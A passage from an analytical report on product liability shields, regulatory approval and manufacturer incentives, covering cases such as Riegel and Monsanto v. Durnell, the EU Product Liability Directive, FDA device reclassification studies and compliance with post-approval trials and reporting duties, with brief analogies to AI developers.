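Patients found the exception for withheld information very hard to use. The Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that patients can't sue under state law over fraud on the agency. A federal appeals court concluded in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004) that Michigan patients could therefore rely on the exception only if the federal government had found fraud. The agency would first have to discover that the company had deceived it, without the documents a lawsuit could have uncovered.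 Michigan repealed the shield in 2023, effective early 2024.

### The Roundup case

In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides. John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years before developing non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer, and it approved the label without such a warning. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015.

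The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. According to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the majority reasoned that federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A maker must use the EPA-approved label and may not change it without permission, so a verdict punishing Monsanto for omitting a cancer warning would require a different label. FindLaw quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh as writing that if the approval of devices displaced state requirements, "so too must EPA's registration of pesticides".

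Durnell objected that new evidence of danger might appear long before the EPA changed a label. The majority answered that makers must report such evidence to the EPA, which can ask for more, and that anyone can petition the agency.

Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) describes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent in detail. She argued that federal law already forbids the sale of pesticides without adequate warnings, so Missouri law required nothing extra. Her best evidence was an earlier Roundup label. In 1999, the EPA approved a label with no warning that the product could leak. It then found that the product could leak or spray onto the user, and fined Monsanto for selling it with the approved label. The EPA could not have done so if approval had settled what the law required. The majority held that the provision behind such fines concerns only the EPA's own enforcement.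 Under that reading, the EPA can go back on its approval of a label, but an injured user can't ask a jury to do so.

In The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), the law professor Michael Herz reports that Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and that some 69,000 lawsuits were pending. Plaintiffs can still pursue claims that don't depend on the label, such as those over the product's design, but failure to warn had been their most successful argument.

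Lawyers disagree about how widely the ruling applies. Herz considers it a narrow reading of one provision in one statute. The law firm Dechert expects it to help companies in other industries, and notes that the Court listed similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics, nutrition labels, meat and poultry. But the statutes on over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics separately preserve product liability lawsuits, so Congress can evidently require uniform labels and still leave makers liable. Whether approval protects a company under any future scheme will probably depend more on the wording of the statute than on how carefully the regulator reviews the product.

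### The European rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is closer to the ordinary American rule. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm she suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. Compliance does not create a presumption that the product was free of defects, and the court weighs it only as one circumstance among others.

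Compliance excuses a maker completely only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. For example, a company whose flame retardant poisoned someone would have a complete defence if the law had required that particular retardant, but not if a regulator had merely accepted the company's own choice.

The directive also reduces what a maker can gain from not looking for hazards. Makers aren't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered while they controlled the product, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the particular maker knew. If a maker refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Software makers also remain liable for defects caused by their updates or by failing to provide an update needed for safety, so a developer that still controls its software a year after release can't rely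 on the approval it had on release day.

### Who pays when the maker doesn't

When the law shields a manufacturer, the loss falls on the patient, though sometimes a doctor pays part of it. Levine settled with the health centre and the clinician before suing Wyeth, and the court deducted that settlement from the jury's award. If the Supreme Court had ruled for Wyeth, she would have kept only the settlement. In a case like Riegel's, the patient could try to sue the doctor for ignoring the label. But a doctor who uses an approved device correctly has done nothing wrong if it fails, so the patient may have nobody to sue.

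Under American common law, a certifier that carelessly inspects a product for its maker can be liable to strangers who rely on the inspection. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. English courts have been less willing to hold certifiers liable. In 1995, the House of Lords decided a case in which a ship classification society's surveyor had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because the shipowner was already responsible to them.

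The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that national law decides whether patients can sue the private body that certified a medical device. The EU's new product liability directive doesn't list certifiers among the businesses liable for defective products.

Government examiners have even more protection. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), families and an airline sued over a fire on a Boeing 707 whose design the Federal Aviation Administration had certified. The Supreme Court held that the agency was immune for choosing to check only samples of manufacturers' work, and said that the manufacturer was responsible for making a safe aircraft. The government can be liable if its officials ignore a specific mandatory step, as the Court held in a polio vaccine case four years later, but not for choosing to inspect less closely. If the law shields both the manufacturer and the examiner,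 neither faces much financial risk from a fault that both missed.

When approval blocks a lawsuit, health insurers and public programmes often pay for the injured person's treatment and can't recover the money from the maker. The victim bears lost wages, pain and whatever the insurance doesn't cover. Congress did better by people injured by childhood vaccines. When it restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers in 1986, it also set up a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates the injured without proof of fault. But the fund gives makers little reason to look for hazards, because the tax per dose is the same whether a maker's vaccine is safer or more dangerous than others of its type.

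### The case for a compliance defence

The vaccine law is also the best example of why a legislature might want to shield companies from lawsuits. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), lawsuits in the 1980s drove two of the three American makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough out of the market. The remaining company estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Schwartzstein and Shleifer thought complete immunity might be justified for some products, including vaccines. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) took a milder view of products in general. It said that critics of liability may have exaggerated the problem, but that lawsuits could still be distorting innovation and lawmakers might redesign liability to complement regulation.

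Another argument is that regulators can weigh benefits that juries never see. In *Riegel*, Scalia observed that the patients helped by a risky device are not in the courtroom. The Food and Drug Administration once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. A jury that heard only about one child's death might have judged the pump defective, even though more children with failing hearts might have died without it.

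Fairness and consistency are also reasons to protect companies whose labels were approved. A company that sells across the country could face 50 states' standards for a proper warning, and juries in the same state may disagree. Dechert reports that the majority in *Durnell* objected to exposing makers to liability "for doing what EPA required them to do". That objection is strong where the maker had no choice, but weaker where the maker wrote the label itself and never asked to change it, though it could have.

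The claim that lawsuits hold back innovation also needs evidence from the industry in question. Scalia suggested that Congress had cared more about patients who would go without new devices than about those injured by approved ones. Stevens, who agreed with him on the result, replied that nothing in the law's history showed that Congress thought lawsuits had held back the development of devices. He called Scalia's reasoning "a policy argument advanced by the Court, not by Congress".

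### What the regulator doesn't know

A compliance defence depends on the regulator knowing enough to replace the jury. The regulator gets most of its information from the manufacturer, and the record in *Wyeth v. Levine* shows that even an agency with full powers of approval may pay little attention to a specific danger. In that case, Breyer (2009) wrote that state lawsuits will sometimes help the agency "uncover unknown drug hazards". Ginsburg quoted a former chief counsel of the agency who had described approval and liability as separate layers of protection, since even a thorough review can't anticipate every problem.

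Liability may also be stricter than regulation. Kahn (1994), in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic*, argued that American product liability law often demanded at least as much care as federal safety rules, and that damages were usually much larger than regulators' fines. Courts had held that virtually all federal crash-protection standards for cars demanded no more than liability law did, and that most demanded less. Kahn compared adding such a rule to "concurrent life sentences", where the second has little extra effect. If that is right, a compliance defence removes the stronger incentive to take care. But Kahn inferred this from legal standards and penalties, and didn't measure how carmakers would behave without the threat of lawsuits.

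A shielded maker may also choose to learn less about its own product. George Horvath, a law professor and former physician, makes this argument in a 2026 article, *Medical Device Dangers*. He starts with the poor information patients get. One study of a partial knee replacement put the risk of needing another operation within ten years at 5.8%, but its data were compatible with anything from 2.5% to 13.2%. A bigger study would narrow the range. But the average pivotal study for the agency's approval takes nearly five years and costs $31 million, and a bad result can ruin the product's sales. A maker that considers only its market is therefore often better off not running such a study.

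Horvath sees two outside pressures that can overcome this reluctance, regulators' demands for evidence and patients' lawsuits, and each partly makes up for the other's weakness. Premarket approval requires makers to run clinical trials but blocks most lawsuits. Makers of devices with 510(k) clearance face much weaker demands for evidence, but patients can sue them. Both pressures are weak when a maker modifies a device that already has premarket approval. The agency can approve the new version through a supplement to the original application and rarely asks for new clinical trials, yet the new version keeps the full protection from lawsuits. Makers have changed some devices dozens or even hundreds of times in this way.

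Horvath's main concern is a further protection that courts have created by interpretation. Comment k, which the American Law Institute added to an earlier Restatement in 1965, exempts some valuable but unavoidably dangerous products, such as the rabies vaccine, from strict liability. Horvath analysed the rulings that apply the comment to medical devices and found that over the past quarter-century courts have used it aggressively to limit makers' liability, though neither statute nor precedent required them to. Makers of devices with 510(k) clearance then face less of the legal pressure that was supposed to make up for the agency's lighter review.

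Horvath's data cover judges' decisions but not the studies that makers ran or abandoned afterwards, so the effect on makers' research is an inference from their incentives. The argument is most convincing for modified devices, because the maker keeps protection it earned with evidence about an earlier version. An AI developer would be in much the same position if passing an evaluation gave it legal protection that carried over to every later update of the model.

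## Medical devices when approval and its legal protection changed

Horvath could only infer from incentives that legal protection leads device manufacturers to learn less about their products. Measuring the effect requires similar products that gained or lost protection at different times. The US Food and Drug Administration has created roughly these conditions by moving types of medical device between its three risk classes.

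Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need premarket approval from the FDA, while Class II devices typically need only 510(k) clearance. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need neither, and the maker just registers its factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of satisfying the FDA was $75 million for a premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k) clearance.

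Once the agency knows enough about a type of device, it can move it to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies what happened after such moves. They are useful to study because liability didn't always change along with the review. In the 1990s, American courts often protected makers of both approved Class III devices and cleared Class II devices from state lawsuits. Makers of Class I devices had no approval to cite. A move from Class III to Class II therefore made the review lighter but left the protection in place, while a move from Class II to Class I removed both.

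Rogers's theory, which resembles Shavell's model of liability and regulation, assumes that buyers can't see how safe a device is. Under that theory, removing legal protection improves safety only if the regulator had required less care than manufacturers would take under the threat of lawsuits. That is plausible for Class II devices, since the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance was not enough to assure safety.

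### How the comparison works

Rogers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much an outcome changed for affected products with how much it changed for similar unaffected ones. Suppose injury reports for a reclassified hospital bed rose from 2 a year to 5, while reports for a comparable device rose from 2 to 9. The estimated effect of reclassification is 3 − 7 = −4 reports a year, even though reports about the bed went up. The method assumes that reports for both devices would have risen equally if the agency had not reclassified the bed. Rogers found no sign that trends for affected and unaffected products had already differed in the years before reclassification.

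The agency reclassified different devices in different years, which can distort a simple analysis. Such an analysis may compare newly reclassified devices with ones reclassified earlier, which may still be changing as a result. Rogers avoided this with a "stacked" design, which builds a separate dataset for each reclassified device type and its own comparison types, then analyses all the datasets together.

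No comparison group is ideal, so Rogers built three. The first contains device types that the agency reclassified only after the study period, and so evidently considered suitable for the same treatment. The second contains devices for similar ailments. For example, Rogers compared daily-wear soft contact lenses, which moved to Class II, with extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III. The third, which Rogers preferred, matches each reclassified type with the two never-reclassified types whose records over the previous five years were most similar to its own.

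The history suggests that the agency did not reclassify devices just as they were becoming safer for other reasons, which would have made the results misleading. The agency took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses because the key data were in companies' confidential applications. It moved Class II devices to Class I in two batches, in 1996 and 1998, largely in response to legislation. It chose those devices by their past levels of injury rather than by recent trends.

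Rogers measured safety mainly by counting serious events (deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening incidents) in the agency's database of device reports from 1992 to 2019. Injuries depend on more than a maker's vigilance, so Rogers also searched patents for words such as "hazard", "unsafe" and "injury". One matching patent describes adding over-pressure alarms to medical gas gauges to reduce the risk of explosion.

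### From Class II to Class I

After devices lost both the review and the legal protection, hospitalisations were an estimated 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been, judging by comparison devices. Deaths were an estimated 40–70% lower, but the statistical evidence for that is weaker. The chance that a device type had at least one safety-related patent in a given year roughly doubled, from just under 5%. Rogers also found an increase using two other ways of identifying such patents.

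Recalls also fell relative to the comparison group, but only after about seven years. Until then, the two groups had similar numbers of recalls. Afterward, each reclassified device type had about 0.5 fewer recalls a year, a difference of roughly half the comparison group's average. Recalls are harder to hide than injuries, but they also depend on how closely the agency watches a product, and it may watch Class I devices less closely.

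Reported injuries probably didn't fall in absolute terms, despite the percentage reductions. In Rogers's preferred comparison, reclassification lowered hospitalisations by 1.77 a year for each device type, but these types had averaged only 0.14 a year beforehand. If 1.77 is 61–71% of the number expected without the change, the expected number was between 2.5 and 2.9, and the actual number was between 0.7 and 1.1. So reports rose in both groups, but far less for the reclassified devices. One reason for the general rise is that the database began including manufacturers' own reports in 1996, the year of the first batch.

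The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier draft of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) put the fall in hospitalisations at 93–97%. The draft put the increase in new companies entering the market at 200%, compared with 72% in the 2025 version. The safety results kept the same direction, but in the preferred comparison the estimates for hospitalisations and deaths became less statistically certain. Rogers (2023) also calculated that moving every Class II device to Class I could be worth $132 billion a year. The 2025 version makes a narrower case, for devices that have been on the market for decades.

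### From Class III to Class II

The agency moved 12 types of device, including contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Rogers concludes that safety did not systematically change. Results for deaths and life-threatening events vary with the comparison group, but hospitalisations rose. In the preferred comparison, the increase was about three a year for each device type, from a base of 0.25, and was statistically significant. With an alternative estimation method, the increase is significant against all three comparison groups.

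Serious events may have increased because more devices were in use, even if each device was as safe as before. Companies had been submitting about one new device of each type a year, and reclassification added about three more. In Rogers's 2023 draft, dividing serious events by the number of medical procedures made the increase disappear, but only six of the device types could be linked to procedures. The 2025 version links only three, which Rogers considers too few for the calculation.

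The patent evidence is also inconclusive, because Rogers's main measure shows many more safety-related patents after these moves, while the two alternative measures show slightly fewer. A lighter review that leaves legal protection in place may therefore have made devices less safe, as the economic models would predict if premarket approval had been catching real faults. But the evidence covers only 12 device types and includes no good measure of how much the devices were used, so it can't rule out that nothing changed.

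### Two tests of the liability explanation

Class I devices could have become safer for reasons other than the loss of legal protection. Makers no longer needed clearance, so they could redesign their products faster, and new competitors might have forced them to improve. Rogers ran two tests to find out whether liability was responsible.

If liability was the reason, large companies should have responded more than small ones, which more often lack the assets to pay damages. Rogers divided publicly traded companies into three groups by the size of their assets. In the group with the most assets, the probability of having at least one safety-related patent rose by more than 150%. Smaller companies responded less, and their serious events also fell less.

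That fits the liability explanation, but large companies also have more engineers to move from paperwork to design, and better-known reputations to protect. The analysis also leaves out private companies, including most start-ups, which are the most likely to be judgment-proof.

A more telling test came in 2015, when the agency moved more than 200 types of device from Class II to Class I. By then, most had no legal protection left to lose. The Supreme Court had weakened it in *Lohr* in 1996, and *Riegel* in 2008 restored some of it, but mainly for devices subject to requirements written specifically for them. If faster redesign or competition had caused the earlier gains, similar gains should have followed the 2015 change. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths, life-threatening events or recalls, even though competition increased more than it had after the 1996 and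 1998 changes. About five additional companies a year patented in each device type during the first two years, compared with about one after the earlier changes.

| Change | Review before sale | Legal protection | Reported harm compared with similar devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class III to II, 12 types | Strict to lighter | Kept | Hospitalisations rose, other results mixed |
| Class II to I, 1996 and 1998 | Lighter to none | Lost | Fell |
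| Class II to I, 2015 | Lighter to none | Mostly gone already | No significant change |

The 2015 change also comes closest to showing how a review affects safety when liability stays the same. If makers had been relying on the agency to find their mistakes, ending the review should have made them more careful, but it would also have let through any mistakes the agency had been catching. Since harm didn't change, either both effects were small or they cancelled out. Either way, the lighter review wasn't doing much for safety on balance.

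However, the 2015 test may have ended too early. Most of the fall in serious events after the 1996 and 1998 changes came five to seven years later, but the injury data stop in 2019, only four years after 2015. Rogers followed recalls for up to eight years, but in the earlier episode recalls diverged only after about seven years.

### Use, reporting and timing

An injury count can fall because people use a device less. Rogers could adjust for this for 15 of the device types that moved to Class I, by dividing serious events by the number of related procedures in insurance claims. The adjusted decline was somewhat larger. Ten of the 15 are laboratory tests, such as those for protein in blood, so they may not represent hospital beds or breathing equipment well.

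Companies might also report fewer of the injuries that happen, because a maker that has just lost its protection from lawsuits has a new reason to keep injuries off the record. Rogers replies that the law requires makers to report serious events, and that reports didn't fall after 2015. The 2015 result shows that moving to Class I doesn't by itself reduce reporting, but liability didn't change then, so the result can't show how makers report when liability rises. Serious reports from hospitals and others outside the companies also fell after the 1996 and 1998 changes, which is a better answer to the concern.

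New companies also entered the market. More companies and products would normally mean more injuries, so their entry makes the decline more impressive. But newcomers may know less about their reporting duties, and hospital reports are again the best safeguard against underreporting.

The hardest problem is that the Supreme Court decided *Lohr* in 1996, the year of the first batch of reclassifications and two years before the second. The decision weakened the protection of Class II devices generally. Devices that stayed in Class II are therefore a poor comparison, because they lost much of their protection at about the same time as the reclassified devices. Rogers's preferred comparison group includes them along with devices that had always been in Class I, which are a good comparison because they never had any protection to lose.

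If liability explained the whole effect, the effect should be small when the comparison devices had also lost legal protection. But the largest estimated fall in hospitalisations, 3.39 a year, comes from comparing the reclassified devices with types that stayed in Class II until 2019. This result fits poorly with the liability explanation, although the estimate is imprecise and some courts may have kept protecting Class II devices after *Lohr*. Rogers provides fairly strong evidence that ending a light review of these devices did no harm, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits made them safer.

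The results also apply to a kind of product whose risks were already well understood. For the 1998 batch, the agency required that a device type have no recent reported deaths and that what made it safe be well understood. Changes to the device also had to be either easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk. Makers of such devices know what to look for, so stronger incentives can quickly produce safer designs. Companies working on a new technology may not know where to look for faults, even if they want to find them.

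Rogers found some sign of this difference, since within each kind of move the safety results were better for device types that had been on the market longer. The estimated effect on the share of reports that were serious turned from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to Class II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough, because the first rests on 25 device types and the relationship behind the second is weak. But they give little reason to expect the same gains from removing review of a product whose dangers people are still discovering, a description that fits frontier AI models much better than hospital beds.

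### Device makers and doctors after *Riegel*

The 2008 *Riegel* ruling protected makers of devices with premarket approval from most lawsuits but left the approval review unchanged. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared product categories with high and low lawsuit risk. If makers care about liability, the new protection should matter more to those whose products had a high risk of lawsuits.

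After the ruling, approvals increased more for high-risk categories than for low-risk ones. *Responses to Liability Immunization*, a working paper by the same two researchers (McMichael and Gentry, 2019), described the pattern as a rise in applications. Applications show makers' choices more directly than approvals, which also depend on how quickly and generously the agency decides.

The increase may have come from makers bringing out risky devices, some useful and some not, that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market. Or makers may have chosen premarket approval over 510(k) clearance, for devices eligible for either, to get the legal protection. In that case, the protection led them to gather more clinical evidence before selling, which is crowding in. Neither explanation shows how hard makers looked for faults after approval, when they were protected from most lawsuits.

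Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with medical devices, in a way consistent with liability shifting from makers to doctors. Doctors may therefore make up for some of the care that a shielded maker gives up, by choosing another device or using the same one more cautiously, but they can't correct a flaw in a device's design.

The study depends on the 2008 *Riegel* ruling having surprised device makers. McMichael and Gentry call the new immunity unexpected and immediate, but a federal appeals court had protected a maker with premarket approval three years earlier, in *McMullen*. In the states under that court, *Riegel* confirmed an existing rule. If many makers already expected protection, comparing the years before and after 2008 would understate the effect of that protection.

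### Vaccines and small aircraft

The federal vaccine programme described earlier, which took effect in 1988, also changed makers' liability but not the requirement for Food and Drug Administration approval. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that vaccine prices fell and that safety, measured by reports of adverse events, did not change.

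Their explanation is that liability raises costs without improving safety when the regulator already requires more care than the threat of lawsuits would produce. Rogers's results suggest the opposite for Class II devices, where the regulator required little and the threat of lawsuits may have led to more care. Both findings fit Shavell's model, and together they imply that a legal shield does more damage the weaker the approval process is.

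Rogers points out in a 2023 draft that Philipson and colleagues compare regulation alone with regulation and liability together, so their study can't show how well liability would work by itself. The reports of adverse events have the same weaknesses as the device database. A small change in a vaccine's safety would be hard to detect in them, as would a fall in makers' vigilance that hadn't yet led to an injury.

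Congress gave makers of small aircraft narrower legal protection in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which generally bars crash victims from suing the manufacturer once the aircraft is more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that age limit to compare aircraft before and after their makers became exempt.

Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once the exemption began. The manufacturer had designed and sold the aircraft long before, so it is unlikely to have caused the decline. They attribute it to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, and they found direct evidence of safer behaviour. Like the doctors after *Riegel*, the owners and pilots responded to the manufacturer's legal protection.

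But this result provides little evidence about crowding out among makers. The aircraft's government certification stayed the same throughout, and a manufacturer designing a new aircraft in 1995 still faced 18 years of possible lawsuits. If the exemption had made its designs worse, the effect would appear in newer aircraft, but the study covers only old ones.

### Lawsuits and innovation

The threat of lawsuits may make companies safer, but it might also stop them from making useful products. Rogers cites an estimate that liability can cost device companies up to 3.8% of their revenue. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that the effect of such costs on new medical technology depends on who faces the lawsuits.

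*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2018) examines a crisis in medical implants around 1990. Jaw implants had failed in many patients, and their maker, Vitek, went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for new implants fell substantially compared with those for other medical devices, but patents for the materials themselves did not change significantly.

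The episode shows a problem with judgment-proof companies that Shavell's basic model leaves out. When the maker can't pay, victims look for a company in the supply chain that can, even though it may have had little influence over the product's safety. Implants were a tiny market for DuPont, so leaving it was easier than checking how every customer used the material. Congress later gave suppliers of implant materials legal protection but left implant makers liable.

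*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), an earlier study by the same economists, found that liability can also encourage innovation. When states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, medical device patents declined, most of all in fields where patients often sue. One likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that helps them avoid mistakes, and companies invent it.

Rogers's results don't show that liability slowed innovation in Class I devices. Patents increased after the 1996 and 1998 changes, although the increase was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. But those changes both removed the cost of clearance and added legal risk, so the savings may have masked some of the risk's effect on innovation. The 2015 change removed the cost without adding the risk, and a much larger increase in companies patenting new devices followed.

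## How drug and device makers act after approval

Whether a manufacturer does the safety work required once its product is on sale is a more direct sign of how hard it looks for faults than injury counts or patents are. US law requires some drug companies to run further trials after approval and requires device makers to report injuries and malfunctions. Both duties have deadlines, so researchers can check which companies meet them.

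### Drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA has granted accelerated approvals since 1992, originally to get HIV drugs to patients sooner. A company must normally show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Under accelerated approval, it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. For example, the FDA may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it extends lives. The company must then run a confirmatory trial of whether the drug has that benefit, usually while selling it. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

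These trials mainly test whether a drug works, but they can also expose harm. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of Avastin, which failed to extend the lives of breast cancer patients partly because more of them died from the treatment.

Many confirmatory trials run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the required trials for 104 of them. At least one trial was past its original completion date for 35 of these, including four with trials between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue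 trials.

That count leaves out trials that finished late, and many of the 104 weren't due yet. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, looked only at trials that companies had finished, or should have finished, by September 2021. Of 100 such trials, 54 were late. Companies had completed half of the 54, typically a year after the deadline, and 24 were still unfinished. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* is more favorable. Of 30 approvals that had waited unusually long for confirmation, it classes 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only under revised schedules.

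Few companies skip the confirmatory trial entirely. In *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, Ronnebaum reviewed approvals up to December 2025, excluding vaccines and gene therapies. Trials had confirmed the benefit in 60% of cases and were still running in 26%. The other 14% were withdrawn, including 3% for which nobody had conducted the trial.

But a company can sell a drug for years without confirming that it works. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe Exondys 51, which Sarepta Therapeutics developed for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought that a worthwhile drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level. Dystrophin stayed below 1% in the Exondys 51 trials, but the agency still granted the drug accelerated approval in 2016. Sarepta missed its deadline for confirmatory evidence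 and kept selling the drug. In November 2025, it published trial results for two similar drugs, which had not significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs. It still plans to seek full approval for both.

### After the 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Under FDA guidance, a trial normally counts as under way only if it has started enrolling patients and is on course to finish by a reasonable date. Companies must now report on these trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw approvals faster.

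Most companies now seem to start confirmatory trials in time. According to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*, 11 novel products received accelerated approval in 2023, and all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had confirmatory studies under way or completed. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that the FDA has also begun turning down applications whose trials are not far enough along. But early starts were already common. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, 100 of 133 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 had a confirmatory trial running from the outset. That sample leaves out approvals still waiting for a result, so the true share was probably lower.

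Confirmatory trials that start before accelerated approval give earlier answers. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* cites FDA data on cancer drugs, which took an average of 3 years to reach full approval if the trial was already running and 4.9 years if it began afterwards. The gap doesn't show that companies worked harder on the early trials. If two identical trials each take five years, and one begins two years before accelerated approval and the other at approval, the first will finish three years after approval and the second five.

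*The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, reports that 24 confirmatory requirements were overdue in January 2026. Seven were more than a year late, and the median delay was about 4.6 months. The inspector general's 2022 figure of 35 is not directly comparable because it counted drug applications rather than individual requirements. Missed deadlines also can't yet show whether the reform worked. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the FDA typically allowed 3.5 years for a confirmatory trial, so results for a drug approved in early 2023 would typically be due in mid-2026.

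Trials were already getting faster before the reform. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. The later average may be too low because it leaves out the slowest recent trials, which haven't finished. The FDA had also started getting stricter about failed drugs before Congress acted. It withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking companies to give them up.

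### Required safety studies

The FDA can order other studies after approval, including studies of a drug's known or suspected risks. Of the 1,636 required drug studies open in fiscal year 2024, 1,147 (70%) were on schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. This total includes confirmatory trials and studies in children as well as safety studies. It also includes studies that hadn't begun and weren't yet due to begin, which FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* classes as on schedule. The share is therefore lower among studies that should have started. Companies also owed 750 annual progress reports that year. They sent 78% on time and 9% late, and the FDA did not receive the other 13% during the year.

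The FDA's noncompliance letters seem to have little effect. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, followed 137 studies in children that the FDA had required for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-five fell behind schedule, and the agency sent letters about nine. Seven of those nine studies were still delayed a median of about four years after the letter. The law lets the FDA fine companies for late studies in adults, but not for these pediatric studies.

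For medical devices, a legal requirement seems to make studies more likely to be completed. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* follows 204 studies of 28 devices that received premarket approval in 2010 and 2011. By January 2020, researchers had completed 25 of the 33 studies that the FDA required (76%), but only 88 of the other 171 (51%). The required studies may also have been easier to finish or better funded. Over a longer period, the completion rate for required studies is lower. *Conflicting interpretations and FDA reputation* cites FDA figures showing that by 2021, makers had completed 47% of the 792 device studies ordered since 1991, and another 31% were making adequate progress.

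An expert quoted in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* said the incentive to run proper trials "after the device is already approved" is "so low".

### Late reports of device failures

Device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a reportable way. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million such reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 13.5% were demonstrably late, and another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so their timeliness is unknown, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. News coverage often put the late share at almost 30%, which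 is higher than these figures support. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the maker had learned of the event, and 1,004 of the late reports concerned deaths.

Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for Class III devices, the riskiest, and 6.9% for Class I devices, the least risky. A few companies' problems could have produced this gap, because three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that the legal protection that comes with premarket approval leads to late reporting, even though Class III devices often have that protection and Class I devices don't.

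BD, an infusion pump maker and one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a search through 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD had overlooked the events when they happened, and an outside check then made it look for them. The burst of late reports would be a sign of rising vigilance, even though it would make BD look less punctual than a company that never searched its old records.

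### Vioxx

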